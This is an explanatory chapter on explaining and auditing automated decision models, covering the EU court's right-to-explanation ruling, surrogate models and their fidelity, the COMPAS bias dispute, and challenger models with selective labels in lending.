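In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, and suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a different conclusion about the law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that suggested she had very good credit. It refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets, even after an Austrian court found that it had broken the GDPR. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the EU court what information the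 company had to give her.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated system reached a result about them. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and its main purpose is to let people give their view and contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must also explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one behind the refusal.

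The judgment then comes close to recommending counterfactuals in paragraph 62, where the Court writes that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a suggestion to one national court about one kind of profiling, so it doesn't oblige every lender to provide counterfactuals, and it doesn't specify how to choose among them. But the words "actually applied" set a limit. If the example lender searched for counterfactuals on version 7.3 for someone version 7.2 had refused, it would be explaining a procedure it had not applied to them.

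Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Contesting a decision

Knowing what would have changed a decision doesn't necessarily give someone grounds to overturn it. Philosophers distinguish *recourse*, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from *contestability*, which helps them challenge the decision they received. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that a counterfactual suited to one is usually unsuited to the other. Recourse needs inputs that a person can change, such as debt, while a challenge often needs inputs that a lender had no right to use, which tend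 to be things people can't change, such as race or age.

The right counterfactual can be strong evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, that supports his complaint, though he would still have to show that his illness caused the result and was irrelevant to the job. But it may also be true that more work experience would have got him the interview, and an employer that chooses which statement to release has an incentive to release the one about experience.

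Disclosing every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. A model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of their own race. Ruling this out requires changing attributes in combination as well as one at a time. Three two-valued attributes give seven alternatives to test, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find data errors. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The applicant would notice the error only if the explanation mentioned that ratio, whereas showing her the data on file would reveal it every time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also counts incorrect data as grounds for reversing a decision, and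 argues that standard explanations can only show that the model errs somewhere near the person's case.

Wachter and colleagues presented counterfactuals as useful for contesting decisions, and these criticisms apply mainly to a single counterfactual chosen by the company. Huang and Grote would let people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. Stewart independently proposes a similar legal right, under which a rejected person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to the model version used in their case. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

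They differ on how much help people need. Stewart expects most people to manage without a lawyer by using standard sets of changes. Huang and Grote think many people would not know what to ask, and want case workers who understand the law and the model to help them. Behm, for instance, might not have realised that his illness was relevant to a personality test. Case workers cost money, but without them the right would mostly benefit people who already suspect why they were rejected.

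Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. The gap can't show that access helped people win. Stewart coded the disputes alone and attributes the gap largely to selection, since lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. Nobody has tested whether a right to query the model would change how disputes end.

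Both proposals limit the number of questions because an outsider with enough answers could build a copy of the model. The limit also reduces the chance of finding the question that matters.

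## Imitating the model with a simpler one, and what to do when they disagree

The lender logs 10,000 of the vendor model's outputs a month, enough to build a copy of the model. A copy with five hundred trees would be as hard to read as the original, so the lender would fit something much smaller, such as a single decision tree or a linear formula. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide to methods for explaining neural networks, calls this *distillation*. The simpler copy, or *surrogate*, is *global* if it covers all applicants and *local* if it covers only cases close to a single applicant.

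### Building a global surrogate

The lender can build a global surrogate in four steps:

1. Take the 40,000 applications from the last four months of the log.
2. Label each one with the score that the vendor's model gave it.
3. Fit a decision tree to these scores, and limit it to a few questions.
4. Run the tree on the next month's 10,000 applications, apply the 10% line to its scores, and compare its decisions with the model's.

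The tree might look like this:

| Debt ratio | Second question | Surrogate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.40 | Income above 60,000 a year | Approve |
| Above 0.40 | Income of 60,000 or less | Refuse |
| 0.40 or less | A year or more in the current job | Approve |
| 0.40 or less | Less than a year in the current job | Refuse |

The refused applicant from the earlier examples has a debt ratio of 0.42 and an income of 36,000, so the tree also refuses them. A loan officer can learn the tree's rules in a minute, but may then mistake them for the vendor's rules.

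### Measuring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. For decisions, it is the share of cases in which the two agree. For scores, researchers often use the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the two sets of scores.

A surrogate's fidelity needs to be compared with the fidelity of always predicting the model's most common decision. The vendor's model approves 60% of applicants, so a surrogate that approved everyone would match 60% of its decisions. If a fraud model blocks 1% of payments, a surrogate that never blocked any would have 99% fidelity without explaining why the model blocks the payments it does.

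The lender must also measure fidelity on applications that were not used to train the surrogate. A tree with enough questions could give each of the 40,000 training applications its own branch and match the model's decision on all of them, yet match it much less often on new applications.

Suppose the small tree matches 95% of the new month's decisions. The 500 mismatches are not spread evenly:

| Applicants | Number | Mismatches | Fidelity |
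|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 0.40 or less, under a year in the job | 800 | 200 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 300 | 96.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The tree refuses all 800 people in the first row, but the model approves 200 of them. For the other 600, the tree matches the model's decision but may still give the wrong reason. All 800 have been in their jobs for less than a year, so something else must separate the 600 from the 200.

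Mismatches also tend to cluster near the threshold, where a small error in the score can reverse the decision. Suppose 220 of the remaining 300 fall among the 1,100 applicants whom the model scored between 8% and 12%. Fidelity is then 80% for those applicants and 99% for the other 8,100. The surrogate is therefore least reliable for the applicants whose decisions a loan officer is most likely to reconsider.

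To find weak spots, the lender can check each branch of the tree, or train a second small tree to predict where the first one disagrees with the model. It should check any weak spots again on another month's data, because small groups can look bad by chance. In a group of 40 people with a true fidelity of 95%, there is about a 5% chance of five or more mismatches, which would give a measured fidelity of 87.5% or lower.

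Even a perfect match on real applicants doesn't prove that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the model. In the earlier broker example, a surrogate could reproduce the model's scores from the customers' short time in their jobs, without using the broker's code. The two would agree until the broker started bringing in people with steady jobs.

### LIME, a surrogate for one decision

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a surrogate around a single case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of one application, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then looks for the linear formula g that minimises

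Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the model's score and w(z) is the weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for debt means that more debt raises the score in this neighbourhood.

Somebody has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and that choice can change the explanation. Suppose the vendor's raw score jumps by 0.3 when the debt ratio passes 0.40 and is flat on either side. For an applicant at 0.42, copies with ratios between 0.41 and 0.43 all get the same score, so the coefficient for debt is zero. This matches the model perfectly within that range, but it would lead the applicant to think that debt had no effect. If the copies instead range evenly from 0.30 to 0.54 and all count equally, the best straight line rises by about 0.018 for each percentage point of debt. That line shows the effect but wrongly implies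 that every small repayment helps.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over a surrogate concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica could not query COMPAS, but it obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports two main kinds of evidence of racial bias.

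ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS risk scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. These rates are calculated directly from scores and outcomes, so they don't depend on a surrogate model.

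Second, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants. This kind of model adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, using the same formula as the lender's model. It predicted whether COMPAS rated a person medium or high rather than low, based on race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when the other factors were equal.

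The published coefficients show that the 45% figure describes one type of defendant, not the average one. That defendant is a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. If he is white, his coefficients sum to −1.526, which gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score. If he is Black, the regression adds 0.477, and the chance is 25.9%, or 45% more. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of 26%.

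### The objection about age

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argued that ProPublica's regression handled age wrongly, which undermined its conclusion about race. The COMPAS user guide gives a formula in which the violence score is linear in age. To check this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. According to the guide, nearly everything except age can only raise the score, so the lowest scores should belong to people with clean records and show the effect of age alone. These scores did not lie on a straight line. For the general score, the estimated effect fell by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

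ProPublica had sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). On the estimated curve, a 26-year-old gets about 0.78 points more than a 44-year-old, but the regression treats them as the same age. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white defendants, so the regression could have attributed part of the effect of age to race. In their 2018 preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker had instead claimed that ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship with age. ProPublica's table of coefficients shows that it didn't, and the final version of the paper refers to the three bands instead.

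Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. With boosted trees, the RMSE for the general score was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This test could miss a real difference between groups, because such a difference may change overall error only slightly. Suppose a score gave one of two equally large groups an extra 0.2 points, and group membership couldn't be predicted from the other inputs. Adding group membership to the model would reduce its error only from 0.521 to about 0.511. Yet for people under 33, the curve adds the same 0.2 points for being three or four years younger. The result casts doubt on ProPublica's estimate but doesn't show that the true effect is negligible. Rudin and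 colleagues say their own hypotheses could be verified only by the designers of COMPAS.

### The replies

Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, had already criticized ProPublica's regression as badly specified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the regression was meant only to test for a link between race and high scores after adjusting for other factors, not to predict who would reoffend. That doesn't answer the later objection about age, because adjusting for age works only if the regression captures the effect of age well enough.

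The error rates are still valid despite the objection, but their meaning is also disputed. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. People who consider age a legitimate input may see this as a defence of COMPAS, while those concerned about who is wrongly rated dangerous may see it as an objection to both models.

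Northpointe also replied to the paper about age, calling the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" and saying that transformations of the inputs were beyond the guide's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker pointed out that the description was an equation, and took the reply as a sign that their curve might be right.

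Another of Northpointe's corrections weakened Rudin and colleagues' finding that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. They had counted charges, but Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear, and they now thought that cleaner data might recover it. An outsider whose surrogate uses slightly different inputs from the model's can thus miss a major part of how the model works.

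### Comparing a copy with the outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for auditors in ProPublica's position, who have scores and outcomes but cannot query the model. The auditor trains one readable model to imitate the scores and another to predict the outcomes, using the same people and inputs for both. Both models are sums of curves, one for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. The auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the imitation model's to see where the black box assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

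They first tried the method on models whose workings were partly public. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for one circumstance and one point each for two others. The imitation recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1, and gave zero to every other input. In data from the Chicago police, the imitation gave weight to the eight inputs that the police said their model used and none to the eight they said it didn't.

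COMPAS was much harder to copy. On its scale from 1 to 10, every type of imitation had an RMSE of at least 2, which is enough to move someone from low to medium risk. The amount of data made little difference. The error fell from 2.0 to 1.98 when Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people, and rose to 2.1 when they trained on only 1,000.

Missing inputs were the more likely cause, and this can be tested. If the model uses an input that the auditor lacks and that also helps predict outcomes, the two readable models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. ProPublica's data contained no answers to the COMPAS questions about work, education or drug use.

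The comparison suggested that COMPAS rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their outcomes warranted. Rudin and colleagues object that the missing answers make these estimates unreliable. For example, if age is correlated with the answers to questions about work, their effect will show up as an effect of age in an imitation that lacks those answers. The same could happen with race. The imitation's low fidelity and Tan and colleagues' own test result both support the objection.

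Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, examine a whole class of surrogate models rather than relying on one. They measure a model's reliance on an input by swapping that input's values between people and dividing the new error by the old one, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance. They then find the lowest and highest ratios among the models in the class whose error is below a chosen limit. If even the lowest ratio for race is well above 1, no model in the class can imitate the scores that well without race or a proxy for it. If the range includes 1, the data can't settle whether the system relies on race. The range doesn't cover models outside the class or inputs missing from the data.

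The example lender is in a better position than any of these researchers because it has every input the vendor's model receives and can test a suspicion by querying the model.

### When two explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same decision can also contradict each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how often this happens and what people do about it, although earlier work had shown that some methods rank inputs differently. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the methods disagreed.

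The interviewees cared little about the exact numbers, which 24 of them considered impossible to compare across methods. They looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the score. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If SHAP ranks debt, income and credit bureau score as the top three inputs for a refusal, and LIME ranks debt, time in the job and income, feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same rank in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 1/3.

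One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed, across types of model and data. It then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. In the earlier linear model, where debt has a weight of 2, LIME reports a coefficient of about 2 for every applicant, while SHAP gives debt a value of zero for an applicant with average debt. LIME estimates how the prediction would change if the debt changed, while SHAP measures how far the applicant's debt moves the prediction from the average. Both are correct, but a lender advising an applicant on paying off debt should use LIME.

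In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by penalising neural networks during training whenever two methods gave conflicting results. On housing data, they measured how often LIME and SmoothGrad, which uses the network's gradients, agreed on which of two inputs was more important. Agreement rose from 56% to 79%, although neither method was part of the penalty. On electricity data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

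Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that more agreement between explanations doesn't in itself make a model easier to interpret. Two explanation methods can also agree and both be wrong. The lender could not use this technique because it doesn't train the vendor's model. It may also have less need for the technique, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that explanations of XGBoost, a popular type of gradient-boosted model, already agreed well on many datasets of this kind.

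### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin thinks that lenders and courts should use readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that a surrogate that matched the black box on every possible case could replace it, while any other surrogate gives wrong explanations to some people, who have no way of knowing they are wrong.

Her alternative is a model simple enough for people to check directly. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts rearrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend the rule, but they point out that anyone can see what is wrong with it. They also report that such simple models predict rearrest as well as the most complicated ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary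 for high-stakes decisions, adding that most people never try to build a readable model.

For tables of facts about people, the evidence mostly favours Rudin over the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. When Tan and colleagues predicted defaults on LendingClub loans, their readable model had an AUROC of 0.69 and a random forest had 0.68. For rearrests in Broward County, the figures were 0.74 and 0.73. A lender that scores applicants on income and debt therefore can't easily justify a black box on grounds of accuracy. The objection is stronger for images and text, where the best systems are huge neural networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that critics of readable models point to such systems and consider the loss in performance potentially prohibitive.

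Another reply is that a surrogate can be useful even though it is wrong in places. This is true for a manager who wants a rough idea of what the vendor's model does. The surrogate is less useful to an applicant whose risk is close to 10%, because in the example it gets one in five decisions wrong for such applicants.

Many people who need to understand a model can't replace it. ProPublica couldn't change which risk score Broward County used, and an applicant can't choose the lender's software. For them, a surrogate may be the only option until a court or regulator forces disclosure. Companies argue that secrecy rewards them for developing good models, but Rudin and colleagues answer that academics already build equally accurate models for courts at no cost.

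A readable model doesn't fix the rest of the decision system either. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS paper, agrees that transparency is important but points out that a risk score only informs a judge's decision, and no formula describes how the judge uses it. Bad data can also make a simple model's score wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. Because the formula was simple, anyone who spotted the typing error could at least have worked out its effect on the score.

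### What to do when the surrogate and the model disagree

A surrogate is accurate when its output matches the model's. If the vendor's model approves someone whom the surrogate would refuse, the surrogate is wrong about the model, even if the approval turns out to be a bad decision.

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has a debt ratio of 0.35 and has been in her job for eight months. Using the small tree, it tells her the reason was her short time in the job. She replies that a colleague who started the same week, with a similar income and debt, got a loan. The lender can investigate in five steps.

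1. **Replay the case.** If the result differs from the log, the surrogate may be a good copy of a model that didn't score her. Here, the model returns the logged risk of 11%.

2. **Check fidelity for similar cases.** She belongs to the group of 800 in which the surrogate matches only 75% of decisions, and her score is in the range around the threshold where it also does badly. The overall figure of 95% is therefore no reason to trust the explanation.

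3. **Query the model in the disputed region.** The lender changes her time in the job to two years and leaves everything else alone. The risk falls to 10.6%, which is still a refusal. When it instead raises her credit bureau score by 40 points, the risk falls to 9.4%, and she would get the loan. It then makes the same changes for 150 other refused applicants in the group. The longer job reverses 30 refusals and the better credit score reverses 90. The surrogate had left out the input that mattered most for these people.

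4. **Refit the surrogate and test it again.** The lender lets the tree ask a further question about the credit bureau score and adds the altered cases to its training data. On the next month's applications, suppose 40 of 800 decisions in this group are mismatches, so fidelity is 95%. The lender must check the other groups again as well, because refitting can move errors elsewhere. If no small tree does well enough, it should stop using the surrogate for that group and explain those decisions by querying the model.

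5. **Withdraw the explanations that failed.** The lender searches its log for everyone who was told that a short time in the job was the reason, tests that claim on each application, and sends a correction where it fails. In the EU, the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" makes it risky to leave a reason standing that the model's own answers contradict.

If SHAP and LIME disagree about a case, the lender should first check that both were applied to the same model version and the same question. It can then turn the disputed point into a prediction, such as "a debt of 12,000 would bring her risk below 10%", and test it by running the model with that debt. An auditor who can't query the model can't run this test, which is why the dispute over race and COMPAS has continued despite several careful analyses of the same data.

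## Running a challenger model beside the one in use

A surrogate can show the lender what the vendor's model does, but not whether the model is right. To check that, the lender needs a challenger, a model that learns from whether borrowers repaid. The lender could train one on the 72,000 loans it approved in its first year with the vendor's model, about 2,900 of which ended in default. It would then compare the challenger with the *production model* (the one whose decisions take effect), which banks call the champion.

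### Shadow mode, live splits and benchmarking

In *shadow mode*, the challenger scores every live application, but its scores don't affect decisions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this as standard practice at companies that process transactions at large scale. Shadow mode puts no applicant at risk, and because both models score the same people, differences between applicants can't distort the comparison. The main cost is a second data pipeline. The lender could save money by feeding both models from one pipeline, but then a fault like the one that failed to multiply monthly incomes would affect both, and both might well produce the same wrong answer.

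In a *live split*, the lender randomly assigns each application to one of the two models and acts on the result. This can show how loan officers react to the challenger's scores, which shadow mode can't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. Researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw, so they could measure whether a more favourable score changed the outcome.

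A live split exposes real applicants to a less proven model, and it is slow. Suppose 4% of the production model's approved borrowers default and 3.5% of the challenger's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the lender needs about 23,000 approvals from each model. Making that many loans takes nearly eight months, and the lender must then wait twelve months to see which borrowers default.

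The cheapest option is periodic benchmarking. Every quarter, the lender runs the challenger on old applications from its log and compares the results with known outcomes. The comparison is available the same day, but it is valid only if the challenger did not train on those loans. Benchmarking can't catch faults in the live system, and it covers only people who got a loan.

### What a disagreement proves

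Suppose the two models reach different decisions on 600 of 10,000 applications in one month of shadow mode. A decision is right if it approves an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would default. Every applicant would do one or the other, so exactly one model is wrong on each of the 600.

Let a be the share of applicants on whom only the production model is wrong, b the share on whom only the challenger is wrong, and c the share on whom both are wrong. The disagreement rate is D = a + b, and the two error rates are

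e_P = a + c and e_C = b + c

Adding them gives

e_P + e_C = D + 2c

Since c can't be negative, the error rates sum to at least 6%, so at least one model errs on 3% of applicants or more. The lender can establish this without observing any outcomes, but it can't tell from this which model is worse, and one of them might make no errors.

For credit, though, the 3% floor is too low to be useful. In the earlier table of expected outcomes, the production model approved 240 people who would default and refused 3,000 who would repay, an error rate of 32.4%. Most of those refusals are deliberate. Someone with a 15% risk of default will probably repay, but refusing everyone above a 10% risk makes sense if one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn.

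Subtracting the error rates is more informative. The difference, e_P − e_C = a − b, can't exceed D in either direction, so the challenger's error rate must lie between 26.4% and 38.4%. If it equals e_P, at 32.4%, then c is 29.4%. Both models would be wrong about the same 2,940 people, and the comparison would count all of them as agreements.

The lender can learn more by checking predictions for groups of applicants. Suppose the production model approved 350 of the 600 disputed applicants and refused the other 250. Its average predicted default rate for the 350 was 7%, or about 25 defaults, while the challenger's was 13%, or about 46. A year later, 45 have defaulted. That is more than four standard deviations above the production model's prediction, so that model underestimated the group's risk.

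### Errors that both models share

How much a second model can expose depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of cases on which both models are wrong as

c = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The following table applies the formula to models with error rates of 10% and 5%.

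| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the weaker model makes every mistake the better one makes, plus some others. The lender can't tell which row applies to it without outcomes, because measuring the correlation between the models' errors requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

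Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. Using one method to read the judgements from the models' internal activations, they found that pairing models from different families, an often recommended safeguard, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

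These were language models, so the figures may not carry over to credit, but the reasons for shared errors do. If the vendor and the lender both trained on loans from years of low interest rates, both models will underestimate risk when rates rise. Both models also lack information about whether an applicant is about to lose their job. A challenger is more useful if it uses data the production model lacks, such as newer loans or bank account data, than if it only uses a different algorithm.

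### Disagreement as an alarm

Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested a group of challengers on a commercial system whose workings they could not see. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), they trained five models to find bleeding in brain scans and ran them beside a detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The results for 2,919 scans were:

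| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Disagreement flagged 77% of the detector's errors. But the detector was right on 65% of the flagged scans, and it was still wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all six models agreed. Those errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look much like bleeding.

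Fang and colleagues reduced false alarms with a stricter rule, which called for a radiologist to look more closely when the detector reported a bleed and at most two of the five models agreed. If 5% of patients had a bleed, this could raise accuracy on the detector's positive results by a relative 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. When the detector reported no bleed, the alarms were worthwhile only where bleeds were common, at 30% of patients. These gains assume that radiologists correct every error they are alerted to, which the study did not test.

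Other researchers use disagreement to detect when a model as a whole has got worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called D3M. It uses a neural network whose last layer holds a range of plausible settings, from which software can draw many slightly different versions of the model. For each batch of familiar cases, D3M records the largest share of predictions that any version contradicts. It raises an alarm if the share for a new batch is higher than in 90% of the familiar batches. The table shows how often three methods detected a real loss of performance from batches of 10, 20 or 50 cases.

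| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | Old-versus-new classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | Old-versus-new classifier | 11% | 59% | 59% |

Detectron also relies on disagreement but has to train new models during monitoring and needs the original training data. On the heart records, with 50 cases, an ordinary drift test beat both Detectron and D3M, and D3M's results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

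D3M's main advantage is that it is designed to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records of patients from before 2018 to train a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on patients of other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. The example lender can't use D3M on the vendor's model because D3M requires a trainable neural network, and the vendor's model consists of decision trees.

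*Student-teacher* methods need only the teacher's inputs and outputs. The student is a surrogate for the teacher, and a fall in its fidelity triggers an alarm. The lender could use its small tree as the student. If fidelity fell from 95% to 85%, the applicants would probably have moved into regions where the tree copies the model badly, or the vendor would have changed the model. The best-known method of this kind is STUDD (2023). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) tested it with one type of classifier on seven real datasets with artificial changes added. STUDD did better when the inputs changed than when the labels did, as expected, since it doesn't use outcomes.

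A challenger trained on old loans has the same limit, but one retrained on recent outcomes can reveal a concept shift. After a rise in interest rates, it might predict a 12% default risk for people the production model still scores at 8%. Waiting for full outcomes delays this warning by a year, but the lender could train a second challenger to predict missed payments in the first three months.

### The applicants whose outcomes never arrive

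The 45 defaults resolved the models' disagreement about the 350 applicants whom the production model approved, but there will never be outcomes for the 250 it refused. This is the selective labels problem, and it can be far larger than in this example. In 2012, the US platform LendingClub issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), so 86% of the outcomes are missing. The inputs are also hard to compare, because the rejected files list the amount requested, while an issued loan may show a reduced amount.

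For the lender, the missing outcomes decide which model is better. Count the profit on a repaid loan as 1 and the loss on a default as 9. The 350 approvals brought in 305 from people who repaid and lost 405 on the others, so the lender would have been 100 better off with the challenger, which would have refused them all. If x of the 250 refused applicants would have defaulted, approving them would have earned (250 − x) − 9x. The challenger's total advantage is therefore

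100 + 250 − 10x = 350 − 10x

It is positive if fewer than 35 of the 250, or 14%, would have defaulted. The production model's average score for the 250 was 16% and the challenger's was 7%, so each model's predictions favour that model. The challenger was right about the 350, but that doesn't prove it is right about these people.

The most direct solution is to approve some of them at random. If the lender approves one in five, it makes 50 loans a month, or 600 in a year. If 54 of the 600 (9%) default, the 95% confidence interval is about 6.7% to 11.3%. The whole interval is below 14%, which favours the challenger. If 20% defaulted instead, the experiment would cost the lender as much as 600 good loans earn, and 120 people would have a default on their record. The full results would take two years, because the last loans need twelve months to mature. Chance would also decide which of several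 equally good applicants got a loan, and the lender might find that hard to justify to those it refused.

Restricting the experiment to disputed applicants keeps it cheap. Randomly approving applicants from all 4,000 refused each month would also provide training data on riskier applicants, but about a quarter of those approved would default.

Sometimes a decision-maker can observe what happens after it rejects a case. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on automated cryptocurrency trading, proposes tracking the market after the software rejects a trade. A lender could similarly ask a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though many applicants won't have got another loan, and the terms of those loans will differ.

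*Reject inference* is the statistical alternative. It estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from data on similar approved applicants, and often adds those estimates to the training data. In simulations, where everyone's outcome is known, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) found that models trained only on accepted applicants performed worse than models trained on everyone, and that reject inference recovered part of the loss. A real lender can't check whether reject inference has improved its model in this way, because the true outcomes of rejected cases remain unknown, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out.

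*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the two assumptions the correction depends on. People with the same recorded details must be equally risky whether or not they got a loan, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The example lender violates the second assumption because it refuses nearly everyone above 10%. The exceptions are people approved by a loan officer who overrode the model. The officer may have relied on something that isn't in the record, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment, which would violate the first assumption. When these assumptions fail, the data can often give only a range for a model's performance.

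Evidence from practice is not encouraging either. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a 2004 study of consumer credit by Crook and Banasik, which found that the assumption behind such corrections held only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. An analyst would have to estimate the risk of the 5,780 applicants the bank rejected as riskier from those 169 defaults. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of actual positives that a model catches, collapses.

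### Equally accurate models that decide differently

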